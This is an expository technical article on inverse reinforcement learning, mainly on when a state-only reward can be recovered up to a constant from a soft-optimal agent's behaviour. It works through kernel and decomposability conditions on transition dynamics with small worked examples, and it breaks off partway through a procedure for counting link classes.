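# Recovering state-only rewards from soft-optimal behaviour in a single environment: the conditions on transition dynamics

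## Soft-optimal behaviour and what it leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour, such as a driver's steering or a physician's prescriptions. The goal is represented by a reward, which is a number attached to each situation or choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function. Economists studied their own version in the 1970s, and Ng and Russell gave one of the earliest machine-learning treatments in 2000.

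Rewards are difficult to recover from behaviour because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The extent of this ambiguity depends on how the agent turns rewards into choices, what the observer already knows about the reward, and the environment. Under suitable assumptions about the agent and the reward, it depends only on how actions move the agent between states in the environment.

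### The soft-optimal agent

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward f(s,a) and moves to state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

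The behaviour of an agent that simply maximises its discounted reward is weak evidence of what that reward is. The agent typically takes one action in each state, and many different rewards make those actions optimal. One is a reward of 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for all others. Another is a reward of zero everywhere, since every action is then optimal.

Most modern work therefore assumes a softer agent, which likes reward but also likes to keep its choices spread out. The measure of spread is the entropy of the action probabilities, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The soft-optimal agent maximises the expected discounted sum of f(s,a) + λH, where the number λ > 0, often called the temperature, sets how much it cares about spread. Write V(s) for the most it can expect to collect from state s onwards, entropy bonus included, and Q(s,a)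 for the same quantity after a given first action:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The maximisation has a closed solution. The soft value is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum running over actions, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Better actions are likelier, but none has probability zero. Taking logarithms gives the identity on which everything below rests:

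λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A small world makes this concrete. There are two states, A and B, and two buttons. Button 1 takes the agent to A and button 2 takes it to B, whichever state it is in. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends in B and nothing in A, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Solving the equations gives V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41, and the rest follows:

| State | Button | Next state | Q | Q − V | Probability |
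|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | 11.17 | −1.24 | 0.289 |
| A | 2 | B | 12.07 | −0.34 | 0.711 |
| B | 1 | A | 12.17 | −1.24 | 0.289 |
| B | 2 | B | 13.07 | −0.34 | 0.711 |

An observer sees only the last column and, after watching for long enough, the third. From the probabilities, the observer can compute Q − V, and hence how much better button 2 is than button 1. The observer cannot determine the levels of Q and V, or how much of Q is immediate reward and how much is later value, which is what makes the reward hard to recover.

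In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the decision-maker maximises utility exactly but receives a private random shock to the utility of each option. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that when these shocks come from a centred Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the soft-optimal agent. Economists also reached the non-identification result first. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that even with the discount factor and the shock distribution fixed, the utilities remain undetermined until one also fixes those of a reference option.

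### The rewards that fit one policy

To study what behaviour can determine in principle, suppose the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ exactly. This assumption is harmless for the policy and the transitions. Cao and colleagues point out that if the agent can reach every state from every other, the observed frequencies of its actions in each state, and of the states those actions lead to, converge to the true probabilities as the record grows. Once these probabilities are known, more data of the same kind would not help.

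Knowing γ and λ is a stronger assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) notes that the data cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature λ, because doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. The paper sets λ to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. Determining the discount factor γ also requires outside information.

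Even with all this in hand, the reward stays open. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes exactly how open. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is one and only one reward for which that policy is soft-optimal and v is its soft value:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

The identity implies that at most one reward f is consistent with a given policy π and value function v. If v is the value function, then Q(s,a) − v(s) equals λ log π(a|s), where Q is f plus the discounted expectation of v. Solving for f gives the formula.

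The other half is more surprising, because v was arbitrary. Substituting the formula for f into the equation for the soft value cancels the terms in v(s') and leaves v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) on the right. This equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so v solves the equation. Cao and colleagues rule out a second solution by looking at the states where the gap between two supposed solutions is smallest and largest. The smallest gap must be at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, and the largest can be at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, and v is the only solution.

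In the two-button world, any pair of numbers v(A), v(B) now yields a reward that fits the behaviour. Choosing v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 13.41 returns the true reward. Choosing v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 returns a very different one. In A, it gives −1.24 for button 1 and −9.34 for button 2, and in B, it gives 8.76 for button 1 and 0.66 for button 2. Although this reward is 8.1 higher for button 1 in both states, a soft-optimal agent still presses button 2 with probability 0.711, because the value of B is now 10 higher than that of A, and the discounted gain of 9 outweighs the immediate loss.

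Setting v = 0 everywhere gives the simplest member of the family, the reward λ log π(a|s). Under this reward, the future has value zero from every state, so each choice depends only on the immediate reward. A far-sighted agent and a completely myopic one can therefore behave identically, so the data alone do not determine the discount factor.

The size of the family follows from a count. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, which correspond to the n values of v. In the two-button world, the reward has four entries and the policy supplies two independent numbers, so two remain free. The economists' remedy matches this count because it fixes the utility of a reference option in every state, which is also one number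 per state.

The same freedom is familiar in reinforcement learning as potential shaping. Subtract the formula for one v from the formula for another, write Φ for the difference of the two functions, and what remains is

Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

so any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy differ by a term of this form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced such terms for ordinary maximising agents, as a way for designers to add hints to a reward without changing the optimal behaviour. (They write the term with the opposite sign, which makes no difference, as Φ is arbitrary.) They proved that no other addition is safe unless one assumes something about the environment.

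Theorem 1 does add to their result, though. In one fixed environment, a maximising agent's policy is consistent with many rewards that differ by more than shaping. For instance, lowering the reward of every action the agent never takes leaves its policy unchanged. Soft optimality rules out these extra rewards because the reward must reproduce the probability of each action, not just identify the best one. Even multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which never changes what a maximiser does, changes a soft-optimal policy, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the two-button world, doubling the reward at fixed λ raises the probability of button 2 from 0.711 to 0.858.

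Later work has restated and extended the theorem without shrinking the family of rewards. The same formula appears as Proposition 3.1 of *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which then selects one reward from the family by a least-squares rule. This rule is a convention and gives no evidence that the agent has that reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to infinite state and action spaces and to tasks of fixed length, where Φ must be zero after the last step. The finite theorem assumes that the whole policy is known, but they add that if the observer knows only the paths the agent actually follows, the reward is also undetermined wherever the agent never goes.

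### Why a shaped reward can mislead

This ambiguity matters little if the environment never changes. A shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's expected total reward, so it cancels in any comparison of two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues build on this by using the logarithm of the observed policy as a stand-in for the unknown reward. They prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided the transitions and discount factor are those of the original agent. It also correctly predicts how the agent would behave if some of its actions were removed.

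The log-policy reward generally fails when actions start to lead to different states. Suppose we swap the wiring in the two-button world, so that button 1 now leads to B and button 2 to A. An agent with the true reward adapts, pressing button 1 with probability 0.711 and spending about 71 per cent of its time in B. The log-policy reward from the old wiring, which produced the same behaviour there as the true reward, is −0.34 for button 2 and −1.24 for button 1 in either state. An agent given this reward still presses button 2 with probability 0.711, so it now spends only about 29 per cent of its time in B.

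The log-policy reward failed because its shaping term contained the old transitions. It rewards pressing button 2 because that button used to lead to a valuable state, and it keeps rewarding this after the button no longer leads there. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the same explanation with a deterministic example.

They state the danger for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the state and action, but this claim needs a qualification. If the shaping term is an explicit function of the state the agent reaches, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), its expected value changes with the transitions, and Gleave and Toyer prove that it leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under all transition laws. The harm comes from replacing the term with its expected value under the old transitions and treating that value as a fixed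 function of the state and action. A learner that takes the next state as an input can still fail, because the old environment may offer no evidence about transitions that only the new one allows.

A major reason to recover a reward is to predict behaviour in a changed environment. Someone who only needs to imitate the agent where it already acts can copy its policy without recovering a reward. Cao and colleagues connect this with Lucas's critique of econometric policy evaluation. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict behaviour under the new policy.

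### How much an unknown constant matters

One part of the ambiguity is usually harmless. If v goes up by the same amount c in every state, the reward goes up by (1 − γ)c for every state and action. In a task that continues for ever, adding the same number to every reward raises the value of every course of action equally, so no choice changes, under the old transitions or any others. The usual goal is therefore to identify the reward *up to a constant*, meaning that any two rewards of the allowed kind that fit the behaviour differ by the same number in every state. One of the n free numbers is this constant, and only the other n − 1 can mislead.

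Adding a constant to the reward no longer leaves behaviour unchanged when the agent can end the episode. For example, a task might have one state and two actions, continue and quit, where quitting ends the task after the current step and no reward follows. With γ kept at 0.9 and λ at 1, a reward of −1 per step makes the soft-optimal agent quit with probability 0.61 at each step. Adding 2 raises the reward to 1 per step, and the probability of quitting falls to about 1 in 8,000.

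This happens because the shift was not applied to the end of the episode, whose reward stayed at zero. If we treat the end as one more state, in which the agent remains forever, and shift its reward along with the rest, the constant again has no effect on behaviour. Practical algorithms often do not do this. Gleave and Toyer note that in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method Fu and colleagues proposed, the training data stop before the final state, so the algorithm cannot learn a reward for it. When the constant does affect behaviour, however, an observer who knows that the end is worth zero can in principle infer the constant from the quitting rate.

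### Restricting the reward to states

To fix the other n − 1 free numbers, the observer needs something besides the policy, such as a second environment or known rewards for one action in each state. An option that requires less data, and the one considered here, is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state, r(s), and not on the action. This assumption suits tasks in which the agent cares where it is and not how it got there. Fu and colleagues rely on it for their claim to recover rewards that remain valid when the transitions change.

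In the two-button world, the assumption is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. For the reward in the formula to be the same for both buttons, −1.24 − 0.9 v(A) must equal −0.34 − 0.9 v(B), so v(B) − v(A) = 1. The reward in B then exceeds the reward in A by exactly 1, as it should. If both buttons instead always led to the same place, the agent would have no reason to prefer either one, whatever the rewards in A and B. It would press each half the time, and its behaviour would carry no information about the reward.

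The two worlds share the same assumption about the reward and the same kind of agent, and differ only in their transitions. Kang's requirement is that only constant potentials have a shaping term that does not vary with the action. If the reward is known to depend on the state alone, which environments meet this requirement, and so remove all the freedom that a single policy leaves?

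## The exact condition for recovering a state-only reward

A state-only reward must have the same value whichever action the observer computes it from. Recovery therefore becomes a linear algebra problem, and anyone who knows the transitions can check Kang's requirement on potentials as a property of a few matrices.

Suppose a state-only reward r fits the observed policy π, and let v be its soft value. The formula from the previous section then holds for every action a:

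r(s) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

Choose one action as a reference, call it a0, and subtract its version of the formula from the version for a. Both r(s) and v(s) drop out:

λ (log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s)) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a0)) v(s')

The left side is λ times the log-odds of a against a0, which the observer can compute from behaviour. The right side is the discounted gain in expected next-state value from choosing a over a0. The two actions earn the same immediate reward, so this gain is the agent's only reason to prefer one of them.

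To treat all states at once, let T(a) be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is T(s'|s,a), and let log π(a) be the column of log-probabilities of a, one per state. The equations become

λ (log π(a) − log π(a0)) = γ (T(a) − T(a0)) v  for every action a

and v is the only unknown. The choice of reference action makes no difference to the solutions, because the equation comparing any other two actions is the difference of two equations already in the system. The system may have no solution at all, or it may have several that lead to different rewards. These are separate problems, and an environment can be good for one and bad for the other.

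### Whether any state-only reward fits

An observer can sometimes use the system to detect that the reward does not depend on the state alone. In the two-button world, where button 1 leads to A and button 2 to B, the right side of the equation is 0.9 (v(B) − v(A)) in both states, so a state-only reward requires the same log-odds in A as in B. If the agent pressed button 2 with probability 0.711 in A but 0.5 in B, no state-only reward could explain its behaviour.

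By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if the system has a solution. The derivation above proves the "only if" direction, since the soft value of any state-only reward that fits must solve the system. Conversely, if v solves the system, then λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') is the same for every action, so adding v(s) gives a reward r(s) that depends only on the state. By their Theorem 1, π is soft-optimal for r.

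### Whether only one fits

Now suppose the system has a solution v, and ask what other solutions it has. If v' is another, the difference κ = v' − v satisfies

(T(a) − T(a0)) κ = 0  for every action a

Conversely, adding any such κ to v gives another solution. So v is determined only up to a vector in the common kernel of the matrices T(a) − T(a0), the set of vectors that all of these matrices map to zero. This kernel always contains the constant vectors. Each row of a transition matrix sums to one, so T(a) and T(a0) both leave a constant vector unchanged, and their difference maps it to zero.

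Cao and colleagues show in Corollary 3 that, if some state-only reward fits the behaviour, the behaviour identifies it up to a constant if and only if the common kernel contains only constants (the kernel condition).

Its sufficiency is quick to prove. If κ must be constant, then v is known up to a constant, and so is the reward.

Necessity needs more care, because a non-constant change in v might conceivably leave the reward unchanged, or shift it by the same amount everywhere. Let κ be a non-constant vector in the common kernel. The corresponding change in the reward is

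Δ(s) = κ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a0) κ(s')

which is the same for every action, so r + Δ is also a state-only reward that fits. Let M be the largest entry of κ and m the smallest. In a state where κ equals M, the expected next value of κ is at most M, so Δ is at least (1 − γ)M. In a state where κ equals m, the expected next value is at least m, so Δ is at most (1 − γ)m. The two changes in reward therefore differ by at least (1 − γ)(M − m), which is positive when γ is below 1. Hence Δ is not constant, and the observer has two genuinely different rewards to choose from. (Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing both states with the average of κ. Their last inequality has the maximum where it should have the minimum, but the argument survives the correction.)

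Suppose there are two sealed rooms, with κ equal to 1 everywhere in the first and 0 everywhere in the second. The reward then changes by 1 − γ in the first room and by 0 in the second. This ambiguity is real because the agent can never change rooms, so its behaviour doesn't show whether one room has a higher reward than the other. If γ were 1, the same κ would change the values but not the reward.

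The corollary as printed allows γ = 0, which should be excluded. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the future, so it chooses all actions equally often under every state-only reward, and its behaviour gives no information about that reward. The condition is exact for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Within that range, the condition depends only on the transitions, not on γ, λ, the policy or the reward. It holds unless there is some non-constant score over states whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action, whatever the current state. Kang's requirement is the same, because the shaping term Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') is independent of the action exactly when the expected next value of Φ is. Kang also warns that it is not enough for actions to change the distribution of the next state, because two different distributions can still give some non-constant score the same average.

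The condition fails, for example, if the state records both the agent's position and whether it is raining, and the agent's actions do not affect the weather. The vector that is 1 in rainy states and 0 in dry states then lies in the common kernel, because its expected value tomorrow depends on today's weather and not on the action. Adding a reward or penalty for rain therefore does not change the agent's behaviour. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result for rewards that may also depend on the action. If some part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions, observing agents with the same reward in any number of environments does not identify that reward. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm's state may include customer demand or a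 productivity shock that its own decisions do not affect.

To check the condition numerically, Rolland and colleagues restate it as a rank test. With n states, the condition holds exactly when the matrices T(a) − T(a0), stacked on top of each other, have rank n − 1, the highest possible rank because constants are always in the kernel. The same test determines whether an observer can identify a reward that depends on both state and action by watching agents with two different discount factors in one environment. They found numerically that a grid of 100 cells with four noisy moves passes the test. An observer could therefore recover a state-only reward on that grid, up to a constant, by watching a single soft-optimal agent.

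### A loop with two actions

A three-state environment is small enough to carry out the whole recovery by hand. The states A, B and C form a loop. In each state the agent can stay where it is or go to the next state, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose the soft values are 0, 2 and 4. These values, together with the requirement that the reward be state-only, fix everything else:

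| State | Reward | Q(stay) | Q(go) | V | Log-odds of go | Probability of go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.313 | −1.313 | −0.313 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | −0.313 | 0.687 | 1.687 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| C | 1.873 | 3.873 | 1.873 | 4 | −2 | 0.119 |

The agent likes C best. It usually moves on from A and B, and once in C it usually stays.

The observer knows the map of the loop, γ and λ, and sees only the last column of the table. With "stay" as the reference action, T(stay) leaves every state where it is, and T(go) − T(stay) is

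| From | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A vector in the kernel of this matrix must have equal entries for A and B, by the first row, and equal entries for B and C, by the second. Only constants qualify, so the kernel condition holds. (Each row compares just two states because the transitions are deterministic. In such environments the condition reduces to a property of a graph, decomposability.)

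The probabilities give log-odds of 1, 1 and −2 for "go" against "stay", so the system is

1 = 0.5 (v(B) − v(A))
1 = 0.5 (v(C) − v(B))
−2 = 0.5 (v(A) − v(C))

The first two equations give v(B) − v(A) = 2 and v(C) − v(B) = 2. The observer may set v(A) to anything, say 0, which makes the values 0, 2 and 4. "Stay" leads back to the same state, so the formula for the reward simplifies to

r(s) = log π(stay|s) + 0.5 v(s)

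The probabilities of staying in A, B and C are 0.269, 0.269 and 0.881, with logarithms −1.313, −1.313 and −0.127. Adding half of v gives the rewards in the table, −1.313, −0.313 and 1.873. The same calculation with "go" gives the same rewards. If the observer had set v(A) to 10, every reward would have been 5 higher. Behaviour determines only the differences between the rewards, which are 1 higher in B than in A and about 3.19 higher in C than in A.

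Recovering these differences requires knowing the discount factor, because restricting the reward to states removes the freedom in v but does not determine γ. An observer who wrongly assumed γ = 0.9 would still find an exact solution, since only the product γv enters the system. The recovered rewards would be −1.313, −1.202 and 0.095, so B's reward would appear to be only 0.11 higher than A's, and C's only 1.41 higher than A's.

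### A test of the assumption

The third equation played no part in finding the values. It was already implied by the first two, and this makes it a test. Add all three equations, and the right side becomes

0.5 (v(B) − v(A) + v(C) − v(B) + v(A) − v(C)) = 0

whatever v is. If the reward depends on the state alone, the three log-odds must therefore sum to zero, as 1 + 1 − 2 does. Each log-odds is proportional to the gain in value from moving one step on, and someone who walks once around a loop ends at the height where they started. Neither γ nor λ affects the test, so an observer who knows neither can still apply it.

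An agent that chose "go" with probability 0.731 in all three states would fail this condition. Its log-odds of choosing "go" sum to 3. To produce them, a state-only reward would have to make each state more valuable than the one before it all the way around the cycle, which is impossible. It is more likely that the agent is rewarded for moving.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, which rules out all state-only rewards. Passing establishes only that some state-only reward is compatible with the behaviour. If an agent receives a bonus of 1 for going from A and a penalty of 1 for going from B, the two cancel around the loop and the log-odds still sum to zero. The observer would then find a state-only reward that fits the policy perfectly but is not the agent's reward.

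With a finite record, the sum will not be exactly zero even if the assumption is true. After N visits to a state, the estimated log-odds of an action with probability p have a standard error of about 1/√(N p(1 − p)). For the agent in the table, 1,000 visits to each state give a standard error of about 0.14 for the sum of the three. A sum of 0.05 would be consistent with a state-only reward, while a sum of 1 would be strong evidence against one.

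The same count works in general. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) equations, one for each state and each action other than the reference. The unknowns are the n values, but a constant never matters, so at most n − 1 differences are at stake. If the kernel condition holds, the equations determine all n − 1 of them, and what is left over is

n(k − 1) − (n − 1) = n(k − 2) + 1

independent restrictions on the policy. With two actions there is always exactly one, however many states there are. In the loop it is the zero sum, and in the two-button world it is that the log-odds in A and B agree. On the 100-cell grid with four moves there are 201. Cao and colleagues accordingly call the existence of a solution a non-trivial assumption: most policies on such a grid have no state-only reward behind them.

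Having more equations than unknowns does not ensure a unique solution, because some equations may repeat others or place no constraint on v. If the agent has two buttons that always lead to the same place, it must press them with equal probability. This is a demanding restriction on its policy, but it leaves v completely free. More generally, if the common kernel has dimension d, the number of restrictions on the policy is n(k − 2) + d. For a given number of states and actions, an environment that reveals less about the reward therefore places more restrictions on the policy, which makes the state-only assumption easier to refute.

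### When no exact solution exists

Real records will almost never satisfy all the restrictions exactly. When the kernel condition holds but the system has no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that minimises the sum of squared errors in the equations. This v is again unique up to a constant.

Suppose the observer estimates the log-odds in the loop as 1.1, 1.0 and −1.8. They sum to 0.3, which is about two standard errors from zero after 1,000 visits to each state, so chance could explain the discrepancy, but not easily. The best fit subtracts 0.1 from each estimate, giving 1.0, 0.9 and −1.9, which sum to zero. Dividing by γ gives differences of 2.0, 1.8 and −3.8, so the values are 0, 2.0 and 3.8, close to the true 0, 2 and 4.

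Substituting the fitted v into the general formula gives a reward that explains the estimated policy exactly but varies slightly with the action. The error left in each equation is the difference between the reward for a and the reward for a0 in that state. In the example, the reward for "go" is 0.1 higher than the reward for "stay" in every state. Least squares therefore selects, from all the rewards that fit, the one that depends least on the action, as measured by the sum of these squared differences.

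That choice can give the wrong answer. Suppose one agent has a true bonus of 0.1 for "go" in every state and another has a bonus of 0.3 in A alone. Both produce log-odds that sum to 0.3, so the method attributes 0.1 per state to both. With three or more actions, the method compares every action with a reference action, and the answer can also depend on which one is used. Comparing each action with the average over all actions avoids this dependence.

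Rolland and colleagues use a least-squares formula of the same kind for agents in two environments. As printed, the formula inverts a singular matrix, because constant shifts are always in the matrix's kernel. Setting the value of one state to zero before solving fixes this problem.

Plain least squares also gives every equation the same weight, although some log-odds are much less certain than others. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error in an estimated log-probability. After N visits to a state, with confidence δ, the error for an action of probability p is at most

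ε/(p − ε), where ε = √(log(2/(1 − δ))/(2N))

With 1,000 visits and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.043. The bound is then 0.06 for an action the agent takes 73 per cent of the time, and 0.56 for one it takes 12 per cent of the time. The guarantee is weaker for actions the agent takes less often, and there is none when p is no larger than ε.

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time in tasks of fixed length, assuming that the changes are few or that the rewards combine a small number of features. They found that even small errors in the policy could destroy this structure in the recovered reward, so they replace each exact equation with a band as wide as the error bound and accept any reward that stays inside all the bands. The same idea applies to state-only rewards. In the example above, a state-only reward fits if each of the three log-odds is allowed to move by 0.1.

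### When the system is nearly singular

The kernel condition determines whether the reward can be recovered, but an observer with finite data also needs to know how much an error in the log-odds distorts it. In a slippery version of the loop, "go" works with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, so every entry of T(go) − T(stay) shrinks by a factor of 100. The kernel still contains only constants, so an observer with a perfect record could recover the reward as before.

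If the soft values are again 0, 2 and 4, the log-odds are 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02, and the agent chooses almost evenly in every state. After 1,000 visits to A, the standard error of the log-odds there is about 0.063, six times the log-odds themselves. The observer divides the log-odds by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to obtain v(B) − v(A), which turns an error of 0.063 into one of about 13, while the true difference is 2. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take around four million visits.

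Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, provide a general way to measure this problem. The smallest singular value of the stacked matrix is always zero, because of the constants, and the kernel condition holds exactly when the second smallest is positive. Cao and colleagues propose the ratio of the largest to the second smallest as a measure of stability. This ratio alone does not reveal the problem in the slippery loop, where it stays at 1 because slipping shrinks both values equally. The second-smallest value, which falls from 1.73 to 0.017, is the better indicator here because sampling error does not shrink along with the signal.

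It also matters when the observer has to estimate the transitions. Rolland and colleagues note that rank is "very sensitive to small perturbations". Estimates for two actions with identical effects will differ slightly by chance, so the estimated matrices may well pass the rank test when the true ones fail it. For two environments, they prove that the condition holds for the true transitions whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds a multiple of the estimation error. Applied to the loop, their argument requires this value to exceed twice the largest error in an estimated transition matrix, measured by how far that error can stretch a vector of length 1. This allows errors of up to about 0.87 in the original loop, but only 0.0087 in the slippery one.

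*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank test for identifying the reward only barely passes, and a reward that fits the observed behaviour closely can transfer poorly. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The observer watches one agent in each of two environments. In the first, actions have no effect. In the second, the only effect is that taking action 0 in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The two environments together pass the rank test for every positive β. Yet the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, explains the first agent's behaviour perfectly and the second's with an error proportional to β. Under a third set of transitions, an agent that follows this opposite reward falls about 4.81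 short of the best achievable result. For scale, spending every step in state 1 would earn a total of 10.

The example uses two agents, but the danger is the same with one. Both rewards are state-only, and the second environment satisfies the kernel condition by itself for every positive β. With β = 0.01 and the example's discount factor of 0.9, the agent chooses action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498 under the true reward and 0.502 under the opposite reward. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 for the gap between these probabilities to reach two standard errors.

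## Linked states and the decomposability condition

If every action has only one possible outcome, an observer can check the kernel condition without linear algebra, because it depends only on which states each state can lead to. In 2017, before Cao and colleagues found the exact condition, Fu and colleagues stated a condition of this kind, which they called decomposability.

### Links between states

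Fu and colleagues call two states "1-step linked" if some state can reach both of them with positive probability in one time step. Linking is transitive, so if s1 is linked to s2 and s2 to s3, then s1 is linked to s3. An environment satisfies the decomposability condition if all its states are linked to one another.

Two states can be linked even if no path leads from one to the other. Suppose an agent at a junction can wait there or enter one of two rooms, and can never leave a room once inside. The rooms are linked because the junction leads to both. The junction is also linked to each room, because waiting keeps the agent there. A path between two states does not guarantee a link. If two states lead only to each other, the agent travels between them for ever, but they are not linked because it never has a choice between them.

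The definition leaves open which actions the agent may use to reach the two states. If a single action must be able to lead to both, no two different states can be linked in a deterministic environment, where an action has only one outcome. If any actions are allowed, chance alone can link states. For example, suppose an agent has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other at random. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so we can learn nothing about its reward from its behaviour. Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings the condition is too weak for the result Fu and colleagues want.

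Their own definition includes the actions: states s1 and s1' are linked in one step if there are a state s0 and actions a and a' such that a can lead from s0 to s1 and a' can lead from s0 to s1'. Gleave and Toyer define linked states in the same way. Because a and a' may be the same action, the one-action world still counts as decomposable. Cao and colleagues use that world to show that links alone do not guarantee recovery when transitions are random. Links are enough for recovery when transitions are deterministic, and from here on we assume that every action has one certain outcome.

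Cao and colleagues add that using the same reference action a0 for a' throughout makes no difference. From any given state, the destinations of actions a and b are both linked to the destination of a0, and so to each other. The matrices T(a) − T(a0), which compare each action only with a0, therefore capture every link.

### The same condition in terms of two sets

The states divide into link classes, each a maximal set of linked states. A state that no state leads to forms a class of its own. An environment is decomposable when it has only one class.

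Cao and colleagues also describe this property without mentioning links. They consider two sets of states, S0 and S1, such that every transition from S0 leads into S1, whatever the agent does, and every transition into S1 comes from S0. This condition always holds when both sets contain every state. The environment is decomposable if it holds for no other non-empty S1.

To see that this is the same condition, take any pair of sets S0 and S1 that works, and let u be a state in S1. If v is linked to u in one step, some state s leads to both. Since s leads into S1, it must belong to S0, so every state it leads to, including v, must be in S1. S1 therefore contains either all or none of each link class. If there is only one class, a non-empty S1 must be the whole environment.

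In the other direction, suppose there are several classes. Choose one of them as S1, and let S0 be all the states that lead to at least one member of it. Every transition into S1 then comes from S0 by construction. Every transition from S0 also leads into S1, because the successors of any one state are linked to each other and so belong to the same class. This gives a pair of sets in which S1 is not the whole environment. (If S1 is a single state that nothing leads to, S0 is empty, which the definition has to allow.)

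An environment is "decomposable" when it cannot be split in this way, which explains why Cao and colleagues call the name unfortunate and prefer "reward-decomposable". Fu and colleagues used the name to refer to the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state, because their condition lets one work out the two functions separately from that sum.

"Decomposable" already had a meaning in probability theory. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, and Sevast'yanov, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Markov chain, decomposable*, applies the term to a chain that can never get from some state to some other. This property is different from the one Fu and colleagues mean, but not its opposite. The junction with its two rooms is decomposable in both senses, because all its states are linked but the agent cannot get from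 one room to the other. The pair of states that lead only to each other is decomposable in neither sense. A reader who knows the older term could therefore wrongly conclude that an environment meets Fu and colleagues' condition, or that it fails it.

### Why links determine the reward

Suppose that in state s, action a leads to x and action b leads to y. The equation for the log-odds becomes

λ (log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)) = γ (v(x) − v(y))

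The agent's preference between the two actions therefore gives v(x) − v(y) exactly, as long as γ is positive. Each one-step link gives one such difference, and the differences can be added along a chain of links. If the agent can choose between x and y in one state and between y and z in another, the observer can also compare x with z, even though the agent never chooses between them.

If all states are linked, the observer can compare the values of any two states this way. This determines v, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer prove this half of the result by induction on the number of links in the chain, assuming, as here, deterministic transitions and a positive discount factor.

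Conversely, if there are at least two link classes, the behaviour does not determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose we add 1 to the value of every state in one class. Each equation compares two successors of the same state, which are always in the same class, so both values rise by 1 or neither does, and every equation still holds. The new values therefore belong to another state-only reward that produces the same behaviour. As in the proof of the kernel condition, the two rewards differ by more than a constant.

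If some state-only reward fits the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent in a deterministic environment, then the behaviour identifies that reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Cao and colleagues prove this as Corollary 4, using the kernel condition. A vector is in the common kernel exactly when it takes equal values at any two successors of the same state, that is, when it is constant on each link class. The kernel therefore contains only constant vectors exactly when there is a single link class.

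### Counting the classes

The theorem gives a simple procedure for checking an environment:

1. Put every state in a class of its own.
2. Go through the states one at a time. For each, list the states its actions lead to, and merge their classes into one.
3. Count the classes that remain.

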